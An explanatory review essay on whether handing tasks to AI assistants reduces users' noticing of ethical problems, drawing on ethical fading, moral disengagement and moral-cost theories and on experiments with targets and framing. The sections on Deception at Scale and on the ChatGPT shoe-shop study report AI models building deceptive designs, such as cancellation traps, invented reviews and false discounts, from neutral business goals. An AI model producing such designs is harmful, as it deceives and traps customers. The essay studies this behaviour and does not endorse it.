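# Does delegating work to AI assistants erode users' recognition of ethical problems?

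## What it means to recognise an ethical problem, and how handing over work could interfere

An AI assistant is a program that does work on written instructions. Early assistants answered questions and drafted text. Many current ones, which developers call agents, also plan a task, carry out the steps and return a finished result, such as a booked flight or a working web page. The user states a goal at the start and sees something at the end, but may never see the choices made in between. Some of those choices are ethical, because other people stand to gain or lose by them.

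*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which adds a feature to a program also determines how long the feature keeps users' data, and whether a new screen works with the software that reads screens aloud to blind people. These look like technical details, and a developer may approve the agent's work without anyone having made those choices on purpose. The paper reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and draws up seven open questions for software researchers. The first is whether sustained reliance on coding agents changes developers' "ability or willingness to recognise and address ethical issues". That phrase combines several questions, and a remedy for developers who cannot see a problem may do nothing for those who see it but do not care.

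### Rest's four components

Psychologists usually separate these questions with a model that James Rest developed in the 1980s. It divides ethical conduct into four components: moral sensitivity (noticing that a situation has an ethical side), judgement (working out what would be right), motivation (putting that ahead of other things one wants) and character (doing it). Writers on business ethics often call these awareness, judgement, intention and action. "Recognising an ethical problem" means the same thing as moral awareness, the first component.

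In Rest's model, as *Putting the Pieces Back Together* describes it, sensitivity includes understanding the chain of cause and effect that leads to harm, so awareness takes more than vague unease. This understanding is the part of sensitivity most at risk when another person or a machine does the intermediate work. Narvaez (2017) treats sensitivity as a skill that lets experts read a moral situation quickly and accurately and see what part they might play in it.

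The components are in logical order, but people do not always go through them in sequence. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007), a review of how researchers measure moral sensitivity, found only a moderate link between noticing an ethical problem and judging it. In one test of dental students, the correlation was 0.51 among beginners and a statistically insignificant 0.24 among more advanced students. A good score on a questionnaire about ethical dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that someone would spot a dilemma that nobody had pointed out. Judgement, in turn, accounts for only roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral conduct.

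Real cases can be hard to place in the model. Jordan opens with a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, who examined photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died and voted against recalling the car. He later wrote that concern for human life had kept him awake when he started the job, but that thinking about it had become "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". He had the facts, but even his own account leaves it unclear whether he failed to see an ethical problem or saw one and was no longer troubled by it.

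### How researchers measure moral awareness

Researchers commonly measure whether people recognise ethical problems in three ways. In the first, people read a case and list the issues they think are important, and the researcher counts how many of the ethical issues they mention unprompted. In the second, people read a short story, or vignette, and rate their agreement with a statement such as "There are very important ethical aspects to this situation". Ratings are quick to collect, but the statement mentions the ethical aspects that people were supposed to notice on their own. In the third, the researcher plants a known problem in realistic material and checks who finds it. One study in Jordan's review gave auditors cases in three versions, with a severe ethical problem, a mild one or none. The version with no problem shows how often people report one that isn't there.

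Some vignettes resemble the situation of a manager with a target to meet. People at work are expected to attend to both moral and commercial considerations, so *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* sets the two against each other, and the commercial ones may well be more salient.

Jordan argues that people who know a test is about ethics no longer have to notice for themselves that ethics is involved. Asking "Do you see anything unethical here?" therefore measures what they think after someone else has raised the issue. One study avoided this by interviewing 111 television viewers about a news report on a hit-and-run accident, on the pretext of collecting opinions about TV news. On average, the viewers raised 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in the report.

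There is also little evidence that the measures in Jordan's review are stable. Researchers had given only four of them to the same people twice, and only two of those produced reasonably steady scores. To show that months of using an assistant have dulled a person's awareness, a researcher would need a steadier measure than most of these.

### Four things that can go wrong

In an invented example, a manager at a company that sells monthly subscriptions tells an AI assistant to "reduce subscription cancellations". The assistant designs a new cancellation process that moves the link from the account page to a help menu and adds four screens of offers. On the last screen, a bright button keeps the subscription and a line of small grey text ends it. Cancellations fall because some customers who want to leave give up and keep paying. The manager leaves the process in place.

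She may not have noticed the problem because she was thinking about the cancellation figure, not about customers paying for something they had tried to stop. Psychologists call this ethical fading. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* defines it as focusing so heavily on another aspect of a decision, such as profit, that one no longer notices its ethical side.

Or she may have found it odd that the figure fell by a third in a week, but decided not to click through the new pages. Choosing not to learn about a likely harm so as to feel free to act is called strategic ignorance.

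Perhaps she noticed and went ahead because she wanted the bonus. Or perhaps she noticed but felt that it was not really her doing, because she had only asked for fewer cancellations and the assistant had come up with the rest. The second explanation is an example of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for conduct that breaks their own standards.

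Strictly, only not noticing is a failure of recognition. Half-noticing borders on it, since the manager had to recognise something in order to know where not to look. The other two, knowingly going ahead for the bonus and feeling less responsible, belong to the later parts of Rest's model. They can occur together, but handing over the work contributes differently to each. A manager who knowingly goes ahead for the bonus might have built the same pages by hand, while one who feels less responsible might not have.

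The customer sees the same four screens in every case, so conduct alone cannot show which failure occurred. An experiment that counts how often people cheat through a machine does not show what they were thinking. To tell the failures apart, a researcher has to find out whether the person mentions the problem unprompted, whether she takes an easy chance to look, what she says when asked directly, and how responsible she feels.

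People can notice an ethical problem and go ahead anyway without any AI involved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their knowledge and then making it hard to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about a long war. According to the FTC, company documents showed executives and employees knowingly discussing the problems, and one comment described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* (2025) reports that Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds, while a spokesperson maintained that the company and its executives had always followed the law. The comments come from one side of a lawsuit and do not show what everyone who worked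 on those pages thought, but the people who wrote them would have learned nothing new from a reminder that the process raised ethical questions.

### What the user still sees

The likelihood of each failure depends on how the manager uses the assistant. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) stress in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that handing a whole task to an agent differs from taking its advice, because the agent also plans and acts. Other uses fall between these two.

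| Way of working | What the manager does | What she sees | Failures most open to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Asks how to reduce cancellations, then decides | Several options, with harder cancelling next to better service or a lower price | Going ahead knowingly |
| Draft | Asks for draft pages and edits them | Every screen, but not the simpler designs that the draft left out | Not noticing, if she reads only for style; going ahead |
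| Step-by-step rules | Specifies each screen and button | Every choice she has specified | Going ahead; not noticing, much as if she worked by hand |
| Goal | Says "reduce subscription cancellations" and leaves the method open | Her instruction, and later the figure | Not noticing; avoiding looking; feeling less responsible |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an agent's finished work | A summary, with the pages one click away | Any of the four, with avoiding looking especially easy |

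The manager's view of the process shrinks most when she moves from giving rules to setting a goal. To get the bad process through rules, she has to write something like "move the link to the help menu", and writing it gives her a chance to ask why. When she sets a goal, she names the result and leaves the method to the agent, so she loses that chance. She also gains plausible deniability, since she can tell others or herself that she never asked for this.

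Having to approve an assistant's work should give people back the chance to notice an ethical problem, and it is roughly what they say they want. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI and found that, in their own words, respondents often favoured letting an agent do much of a task while a person kept oversight or made the final decision. How useful that approval is depends on what the person reads before giving it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the possibility that people who receive too many approval requests will start to grant them by rule of thumb, without real checking. For example, a manager who has approved thirty harmless changes this week is poorly placed to notice that the next one is harmful.

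Given a neutral business goal, AI models from 2025 often produced something like a trap for customers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four of these models generate parts of shopping websites, and 81.9 per cent of the components for cancelling a membership contained at least one deceptive design. Across all types of component, instructions that stressed business interests, such as maximising sales, raised the share with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points over instructions that named no interest. The definition of deceptive design included button colours chosen to stir emotion, so most of the cancellation components may not have trapped anyone, but the most extreme let members pause their membership and gave them no way to cancel it. Newer models may behave differently.

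Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, put people in nearly the manager's position. Twenty participants used ChatGPT to build a web page for a fictitious shoe shop, then asked it twice, in neutral words, to make the page bring in more sales or newsletter sign-ups. Six of the first versions contained deceptive designs. All twenty final versions did, with an average of five each, including invented customer reviews and false discounts. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the result, four participants voiced a concern.

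The study cannot show that this was a failure to notice, although it looks like one. ChatGPT's replies often named the tactics, including urgency and scarcity, so participants had the information on screen. One participant noticed that their page made up reviews but still called it legitimate. Seventeen of the twenty held the person who wrote the prompts responsible, which is some evidence against the idea that they felt ChatGPT had relieved them of responsibility. The shop was also imaginary, so there were no customers to worry about. The largest gap is that nobody in the study built a page without AI. People who copied the usual tricks of online shops by hand might have been just as untroubled.

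### The question, and what to compare

The question has two parts. The first is whether people are less likely to notice an ethical problem in a task, without prompting, when they give the task to an AI assistant than when they do it themselves or give it to a human colleague. The second is whether, when they do notice a problem, they feel less bound to act on it.

Both comparisons are necessary. People can miss ethical issues without delegating anything, as the television viewers did when they passed over two thirds of them. If the manager misses the problem more often whether she hands the work to a colleague or an assistant, the cause is delegation itself. Only a difference between the colleague and the assistant would point to something about AI, and that difference could go in either direction. A colleague might object to the four screens or complain about them over lunch, while an assistant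 might build them without comment. But an assistant might also flag the problem more reliably than a junior employee who is anxious to please. People may even judge finished work more critically when it is not their own, in which case delegation would help.

A fair test also has to keep the ethical problem constant. If the assistant's pages are worse than the ones the manager would have designed, she has more to notice, so counting what she catches or misses will mislead. To compare delegating to a colleague with delegating to an assistant, researchers can easily show everyone the same cancellation pages and change only whether they say a colleague or an assistant made them. Comparing delegation with working alone is harder, because people who work alone make their own pages.

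## Theories of why delegation might hide the ethical side of a decision

If an experiment showed managers the same cancellation pages, and those who had delegated the work let the trap through more often, researchers would still disagree about why. In one theory, delegation keeps the manager from seeing the problem; in another, it helps her excuse a problem she has seen. Economists suggest that she knows what she is doing and that using an assistant makes her feel less bad about it. Researchers developed these theories to explain how people behave alone or with other people, and later writers extended them to machines.

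### Ethical fading

The term "ethical fading" comes from Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (2004), whose paper *Ethical Fading* begins with self-deception. People want to serve their own interests and also to believe that they have kept to their principles. They can do both if they stop noticing the ethical side of a decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick name four "enablers" of this self-deception, and all four could apply to the manager with her subscription pages.

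Euphemism replaces a plain description with a softer one. If everyone in the office says "retention flow", nobody has to say that customers are trying to leave and can't. On a slippery slope, a person takes a series of small steps, each close to one they have already accepted. The manager would compare a fourth screen of offers with the three already there, although she might have objected to adding all four at once.

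Errors in perceived causation are mistakes about who or what caused a harm. People tend to see themselves as less of a cause when they let something happen than when they do it, so a manager who leaves the pages in place may not think she has done anything. The remaining enabler is the limits of one's own viewpoint. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes this as a bias towards oneself and away from others. The manager, for example, looks at a chart of cancellations every morning but has never watched a customer search for the link.

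Software can obscure the ethical side of a decision much as a euphemism does, without anyone intending it. When a coding agent makes the kind of choice that Cheong and colleagues describe, the developer may see only a line that sets a number of days to 3,650, which doesn't make it obvious that customers' records will be kept for ten years.

Rees and colleagues also describe when fading happens. Before a negotiation, people predict that they will behave well because they are thinking about their values (the "should self"). During the negotiation, the "want self" takes over, and they focus on what makes sense at that moment. Afterwards, they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. If this is right, people's predictions about how closely they would supervise an AI agent are a poor guide to what they will do when busy, and their recollections in an interview a month later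 are not much better. Researchers would need to observe people as they approve the agent's work.

The evidence for fading is fairly indirect. In one experiment that Rees and colleagues discuss, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more than those who could win $1. Other researchers think the negotiators consciously weighed costs and benefits. Rees and colleagues reply that a bigger prize may turn people's attention towards themselves, so that the ethical side fades. A count of lies is consistent with both explanations, but another experiment separates them slightly better. Negotiators who faced a loss lied more than those who faced a gain, but only under time pressure, which looks more like an automatic reaction than a calculation.

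It is also unclear how unaware of the ethical issue a person must be for fading to have occurred. Rees and colleagues illustrate fading with a trader who knew of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund and its impossibly steady returns. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said. But someone who stops himself from wondering has already begun to wonder, so the example is closer to strategic ignorance than to a simple failure to notice. Tenbrunsel and Messick's emphasis on self-deception is compatible with both. The distinction matters when designing a remedy, because a person who has chosen not to look may not read a clearer report either.

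### Moral disengagement

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people switch off self-blame. Ethics Unwrapped gives the example of shoppers who want a garment they know was made with child labour, and who start to see child labour as less of a problem than they did before.

Bandura described eight ways of doing this. The manager could use any of them.

| Mechanism | How it works | What the manager might tell herself |
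|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good cause | "These subscriptions pay people's wages." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the conduct a harmless name | "It's a retention flow." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "Other companies make you phone them." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the decision on someone else | "The assistant came up with it." |
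| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads it over many people | "Legal and design saw it too." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Plays down or ignores the harm | "It's only a few dollars a month." |
| Dehumanisation | Strips the victims of human qualities | "They're just churn." |
| Attribution of blame | Makes the victims responsible | "They should have read the page." |

Displacement of responsibility, the obvious explanation when an AI assistant does the work, fits awkwardly. In Bandura's typical cases, a subordinate harms someone on orders and holds the superior responsible. Here the manager is the superior, so she would have to shift responsibility down to a program that did what she asked. That may be easier than blaming an employee, because a program can't object. But it may be harder if she sees the program as a tool, since few people would hold a tool such as a spreadsheet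 responsible for fraud.

Describing an AI agent's actions as intentional, as in "the agent decided", could shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that sell and deploy the agent. Cheong and colleagues propose an experiment to test this, and they point out that such a phrase names no accountable person.

Diffusion of responsibility requires several participants, and delegating work to an AI assistant involves several. For example, one company might train the model, another build the product around it, a colleague write the standing instructions, a manager set the goal and somebody else click "approve". Each can honestly say that their own part was small. Scientific American uses the term more loosely, applying it to delegation in general to explain why people who delegate a task may feel less guilty about unethical results.

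### Not seeing a problem and excusing it

Both theories include euphemism. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's theory, the phrase "retention flow" helps keep the manager from noticing that customers are stuck. In Bandura's, she has noticed, and the phrase makes it easier for her to accept. If managers approved more bad pages under the softer name, either theory could explain it. The same ambiguity affects experiments on wording, such as Butterfield's, unless they measure what people notice as well as what they do.

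The theories predict different reactions when someone raises the issue. If the problem had faded, the manager should be surprised to hear that customers can't find the way out, and a plain reminder should often change her decision. If she had disengaged, she already has an answer and learns nothing new from the reminder.

Even this test can mislead, because people quickly produce excuses. According to Ethics Unwrapped's teaching notes, people often make ethical decisions almost automatically and look for reasons afterwards. A manager who had missed the problem might defend herself within seconds and sound as if she had known about it all along, which is another reason to record what she mentions unprompted.

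One process can also follow the other. A manager might excuse the first set of pages with some discomfort, and after a year no longer notice that there is anything to excuse. Scholars do not always separate the two. Codreanu (2026), in a theoretical review of ethical fading in organisations, traces the concept partly to moral disengagement. She also treats fading as happening at several levels of an organisation at once. This matters for delegation because the person who sets the goal and the person who approves the result may each be relying on the other to notice an ethical problem.

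### The moral-cost account

Economists often treat dishonesty as a trade. A person compares what she gains by cheating with the punishment she risks and with the damage to her picture of herself as a decent person. This damage is the moral cost. In its simplest form, she cheats if

G > pF + M

where G is the gain, p the chance of getting caught, F the penalty and M the moral cost. Say the manager's bonus is worth $1,000 and the expected penalty, pF, is $100. If designing the trap herself would feel as bad as losing $1,200, she refuses, because $1,000 is less than $1,300. If getting the same trap from an assistant feels only as bad as losing $500, the total falls to $600 and she goes ahead. She understands the situation equally well both times. In fact she has to, since an act that she saw nothing wrong with would have no moral cost.

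The general idea that self-image limits cheating is well supported. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), a review of how people and machines can lead others into wrongdoing, cites pooled analyses of many experiments in which people generally broke rules only as far as they could justify it. Delegation can provide the justification. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, who has run experiments on cheating through AI, likens delegation to "a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability".

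Moral disengagement could be the process that lowers M, so the two accounts are partly compatible. The economic version adds a motive for delegating. Someone who expects to feel better about a dishonest result if an assistant produces it has a reason to use the assistant for that task in particular, and to keep the instruction vague. Köbis and colleagues report that people generally prefer to have others break rules on their behalf. A manager who no longer sees the ethical side has no such reason, so she would use the assistant for the trap just as she would for the holiday rota.

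### From people to machines

Köbis and colleagues group the ways AI might corrupt people by the role it plays. It can be a role model whose bad behaviour people copy, an adviser that recommends something unethical, a partner that works with a person towards a shared gain, or a delegate that carries out a task for someone.

"Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals", a 2021 review, found little reason to fear that AI would corrupt people by setting a bad example. The evidence on whether adults conform to machines as they do to other people was mixed but negative on balance, and it covered only matters outside morality. Children seemed more open to influence. The review found more cause for concern in AI advisers, because in one large experiment advice from AI and from humans had equally strong effects on people's willingness to break rules for profit.

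People who follow advice may still see the ethical question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that users followed a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of a chatbot. They conclude that advice seems to give people an easy way to escape a dilemma. They infer this from how people responded to the advice, but if they are right, the users had seen the dilemma and wanted a way out of it.

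Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that much of their discussion of AI partners is speculative. People react less emotionally to machines than to humans, which could either discourage or encourage cheating with a program. It may be harder to think of the cheating as doing someone a favour, which removes a common excuse, but people may also feel less guilt.

The delegate is the role closest to a current AI agent. In their review, Köbis and colleagues argue that setting only a goal gives people plausible deniability, and that having someone else do the work spares them contact with the victims. Both points also apply to human employees. For machines, the review adds that people often can't understand how an algorithm works, which makes their ignorance more believable. This argument may be weaker for an assistant that can describe each step in ordinary English, although a user who wants to stay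 ignorant can choose not to read the description.

One of their examples can be explained without a psychological theory. A shopkeeper who lets an algorithm set prices online may not know that it has settled on the same high price as a competitor's algorithm. Without that information, the shopkeeper can't lose sight of the ethical problem or make excuses for it. Some of what looks like ethical blindness in users of AI agents may be the same lack of information, which better reports from the agents would fix. Fading is a stronger claim, that people fail to see the ethical side even when they have the facts.

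The most direct application of ethical fading to chatbots is *Blinded by the Bot* (2025), by Amanda Weirup, Lily Morse and two colleagues, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. In a passage that Cheong and colleagues quote, it argues that people may drop the standards they apply to other humans when they deal with a chatbot, because its identity is ambiguous. They may also worry less about being judged and monitor themselves less. The passage does not report a test of these claims.

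This reasoning also concerns people who negotiate with a chatbot, whereas the manager uses an assistant to deal with human customers. It does not clearly describe people failing to notice an ethical problem, either. A person who behaves worse because nobody will judge her may still know that there is something to judge, which sounds more like being less troubled by wrongdoing than like ethical fading.

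USC ICT's *How AI Will Change the Workplace* argues that teammates normally form bonds and call out each other's transgressions, and that these checks weaken when people interact through virtual assistants. People feel guilty about taking advantage of someone in a face-to-face negotiation, but a person who sends an assistant never meets the other party. This could reduce guilt. It could also make people less likely to notice that they have done something wrong, since another person's annoyed face is one way they find out.

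### Reasons to expect the opposite

Delegation could also make ethical problems easier to see. A person who builds a web page by hand can drift into an unethical design through small changes, such as moving a link or shrinking a button. If she wrote step-by-step rules for an assistant instead, she would have to describe that design in words, though she could avoid this by giving the assistant only a goal.

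Rees and colleagues' distinction between planning and acting gives another reason for optimism. A manager who sets a goal on Monday for work that an agent will do on Tuesday is in some ways still planning, so the "should self" might have more influence than it would during the work. This argument favours delegation in general, even when the goals are vague. However, USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating, Humans More Likely to Engage in Deceptive Techniques* (2020) describes three experiments that suggest delegation can encourage deception.

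A chat with an assistant usually leaves a transcript that an employer or a court might read, whereas a private conversation with a colleague leaves no record. This raises p in the moral-cost formula. Visibility seems to matter in a related case. Lei, Xie and Peng (2024) found in *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* that AI agents led consumers to disengage morally, but less so when the consumers' behaviour was highly visible. However, those consumers were dealing with a company's AI agent and had not delegated anything to it.

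Keeping transcripts might also backfire. If the manager writes "hide the link", the transcript incriminates her, but if she writes "reduce subscription cancellations", she looks innocent. People who know that their employer keeps the chats may therefore set vague goals more often instead of asking for harmful steps, and customers would be no better off. Köbis and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody yet knew how much people fear that a machine will report them.

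Finally, the assistant may raise the problem itself. It could build the pages and add that some members will struggle to cancel, or ask before it moves the link. Such a warning should work well against fading, because it makes the ethical problem visible again. It might also work on someone who had already noticed the problem, since it is harder to ignore a written warning and still think well of oneself. A successful warning would therefore not show which theory was right. A failed one would be more informative, because a manager who reads the warning, agrees with it and keeps the pages has seen the problem. Warnings also carry a risk, because users who get used to them may assume there is no problem when the assistant doesn't give one.

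### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories predict more harm when people delegate, so they are easiest to tell apart by what people mention, choose and feel. The predictions below concern single tasks, whereas moral deskilling, the loss of ethical ability through lack of practice, would take longer to appear.

| Idea | What it predicts for an AI assistant | What would count against it |
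|---|---|---|
| Fading through euphemism | Users mention a problem unprompted less often when the assistant reports in business or technical terms than in plain words | They mention it equally often |
| Fading through a slippery slope | Users miss a bad design more often if the assistant reaches it in small revisions than all at once | They catch it equally often, or catch it sooner because they saw each change |
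| Fading through errors in causation | Users who set a goal are slower to connect the harm with their instruction than users who wrote the steps | Both groups make the connection as readily |
| Fading through one's own viewpoint | Users notice more when the report shows the customer's screens beside the sales figure | The screens change nothing |
| Displacement of responsibility | Users notice as much as people who do the work themselves, but feel less responsible and point to the assistant | They feel just as responsible |
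| Diffusion of responsibility | Felt responsibility falls as more companies, colleagues and agents take part | It stays level as the number grows |
| Lower moral cost | Users know what is wrong, and choose assistants and vague instructions more often when cheating pays | Their choices are the same whether or not cheating pays, or those who cheat cannot say what was wrong |
| Weaker social checks | Users behave worse through an assistant, and better once they have met the people affected | Meeting them makes no difference |
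| Explicit instructions | People ask an assistant for fewer harmful steps than they would carry out by hand | They ask for as many, or more |
| Records | Users who know that someone keeps the chats cause less harm | They cause as much harm through vaguer goals |
| Warnings from the assistant | Users of an assistant that raises problems notice more than people who work alone | They approve without reading the warnings |

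## Experiments on wording and goals, before AI

Psychologists studied how wording and targets affect ethical conduct long before AI assistants existed. Their experiments are the main evidence for the idea that business language can hide an ethical problem, but few measured whether people noticed the problem. Most counted lies or selfish choices, which people can make even when they recognize the problem.

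### Moral terms and neutral terms

Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver (2000) measured moral awareness in 291 competitive intelligence practitioners, who gather information about rival companies and so face the question of how far one may go to learn a secret. The researchers predicted that four things would influence whether practitioners recognised a moral issue: how serious its consequences were, whether its description used moral terms, how competitive the setting was, and whether other people seemed to agree that it was ethically problematic. The results of their field experiment "generally supported" these predictions.

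This is the best early evidence that wording can change what people notice, and it comes from professionals instead of students. However, the comparison does not show which wording made the difference. Calling something theft makes the ethical issue fairly obvious, so the moral words may have raised readers' awareness without the neutral words lowering it. In that case, a manager who writes in ordinary business language would notice about as much as she usually does, though plainer words might help her notice more. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly.

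### Softer words for the same act

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested euphemisms instead of neutral terms. They asked 1,906 US residents to evaluate actions described in different terms. People judged an action more favourably when an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", replaced a disagreeable one, such as "torture".

When the researchers also gave some participants a detailed description of each action, the effect of the term shrank but did not disappear. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from people filling in gaps, since a reader may picture something milder from "enhanced interrogation" than from "torture". Missing information does not explain the rest as easily. If the same holds for the manager with her subscription pages, seeing all four screens would make the phrase "retention flow" less misleading, but she might still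 judge the screens more kindly than if someone had called them a trap.

Walker and colleagues measured judgement, the second of Rest's components, rather than awareness. They asked people to evaluate an action, so they did not test whether people would notice on their own that it needed evaluating. The result fits Bandura's account of euphemism better than it fits ethical fading.

Participants also did not regard the softer terms as lies. In the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*, Walker suggests that people can use such language to manipulate others at lower risk and "often without correction". Office colleagues who understand what "retention flow" means might therefore not challenge the term.

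Evidence on whether wording changes conduct is mixed. *When cheating would make you a cheater* reported that people behaved more honestly when the wording implicated the self ("cheater") than when it named only the act ("cheating"). Two other teams later replicated the finding. Banerjee (2016), in *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*, studied whether moral framing changes behavior in a bribery game, but a 2026 attempt to reproduce the result with new data failed. Neither kind of experiment reveals much about whether people notice ethical problems; someone who reads "don't be a cheater," for example, already knows that cheating is the issue.

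### A weak penalty

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, changed the situation instead of the vocabulary. They used dilemmas in which each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate. A typical case is an industry agreement to run costly pollution filters, which each factory could save money by switching off.

In two of their three studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of inspections, with a small risk of a small fine, than under no system at all. The second study suggested a reason. People tended to see the choice as an ethical decision when there was no penalty, but adding one tended to make them see it as a business decision, in which the sensible thing is to compare the fine with what they would save by not cooperating.

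This study comes closer to measuring whether people recognize an ethical problem, because the researchers looked at how participants understood the decision as well as what they did. But a person who calls something a business decision may still know that it has an ethical side. She may think that the fine settles the matter, much as some drivers treat a parking ticket as the price of a space.

The effect of a penalty probably depends on whether it assigns fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, often lets companies and managers settle a case without admitting or denying fault, and critics say this turns fines into a cost of business. Sooy (2016), in *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, found that penalties that assigned fault made managers more likely to see the matter in ethical terms and to comply. Tenbrunsel and Messick's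 findings should therefore not be generalized to all rules and fines. A fine may make people less likely to think about ethics if it looks like a price, but more likely to if it comes with blame.

### The name of a game

In the best-known experiment on framing, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) changed only the name of a game. American college students, and Israeli pilots in a second experiment, played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Some players heard the game called the "Community Game" and others heard it called the "Wall Street Game".

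According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), players cooperated more and shared the points fairly equally when the game was called the Community Game. When it was called the Wall Street Game, players cooperated far less and most ended with fewer points. The name also mattered much more than outsiders expected. People who knew the players tried to predict from their reputations who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish the players who cooperated from those who didn't.

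Rees and colleagues use this experiment to support their account of ethical fading. They argue that a label changes how people frame a decision, and therefore how much moral concerns come to mind. They also cite an experiment in which people playing the same bargaining game were more generous when they had to "claim" an amount than when they had to accept or reject an offer. But these experiments measured moves in a game, and it is debatable whether refusing to cooperate in a game with known rules is unethical.

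A simpler explanation is that players use the game's name to predict how others will play. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may expect the other player to be selfish and, in self-defence, refuse to cooperate. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, which reviews this work, notes that labels seem to change whether people expect the other player to cooperate, and that some researchers consider this the primary effect. In one version of the experiment, the effect of the name disappeared when players moved in turn and the second player no longer had to guess what the first would do.

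Later experiments have not always found the same pattern. In Cartwright and Drouvelis's *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (2024), one player contributed to a shared pot before the others. Across two studies, contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the player who went first was called a "first mover" instead of a "leader". An earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reported higher contributions under "Wall Street" overall, but the difference disappeared once players' beliefs about each other were taken into account. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports mixed results from a series of games about contributing to a common fund.

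In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott compared the names "community" and "stock exchange" and traced the difference in cooperation to how strongly players thought their interests conflicted with the other player's. This supports the view that a name changes how people see a situation. It doesn't show that a name makes people miss an ethical problem, because a player can see a sharp conflict of interests and also see that taking advantage of it would be unfair.

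The evidence for subtler cues is weaker than the evidence for game titles. Kay and Ross reported in *The perceptual push* that exposing people to cooperative or competitive ideas beforehand affected their intentions in the same kind of game. A close replication in 2018, with more statistical power, did not reproduce the findings.

### Targets and false reports

The experiments on target-setting come closest to the situation of a manager who has to reduce a cancellation figure. In Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, 154 students played seven one-minute rounds, making as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters each time. One group was told only "do your best". A second had a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round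 in which they met it.

Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, round by round, whether they had made at least nine valid words. They put their anonymous workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes while the experimenters were out of the room. But every student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet.

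| Group | Students | Made a false claim at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

Most students were honest, and those who lied did so mainly when they had nearly reached their goal. The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words. The difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant either, so the experiment does not show that money increased lying.

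The evidence that a goal without money has an effect is also weaker than the percentages suggest. In the table, 22.7 per cent is ten students and 10.5 per cent is six. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.096. The difference between the paid goal and "do your best" is statistically significant on either test.

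Schweitzer and colleagues tried to show that the students had lied knowingly. Careless students should have understated their results about as often as they overstated them. That was roughly true of the "do your best" group, but students with goals made more errors in their own favour. The payments also suggest that the lying was deliberate. Students in the paid group could have taken any amount from an envelope of cash, but only one took money for a round without claiming to have met the goal, and that student took one dollar. The others who took unearned money first wrote down a false claim that entitled them to it.

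This pattern fits the moral-cost account well. A false report seems to have made the money easier to take, and a small exaggeration seems to have bothered people less than a large one. The pattern gives little support to ethical fading. Schweitzer and colleagues mention earlier findings that goals focus attention, which could in principle keep people from noticing ethical problems, but they did not test whether that happened here. An earlier version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, included eight studies in which people read about others and rated how likely those others were to behave unethically. Respondents expected more unethical behaviour from people who had missed a goal. These ratings measure what people think of others and are little evidence of what someone chasing a target notices.

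Other experiments with targets have had different results. Economists who compared three ways of paying for a similar word game found the most cheating when pay depended on reaching a target, and more of it close to the target. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes research linking a run of high goals to mental depletion and unethical behaviour. Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated and extended an American experiment on such goals but did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour. She divided 101 participants among three kinds of goal and told only half of each group in advance how the goals would develop. With about 17 people in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

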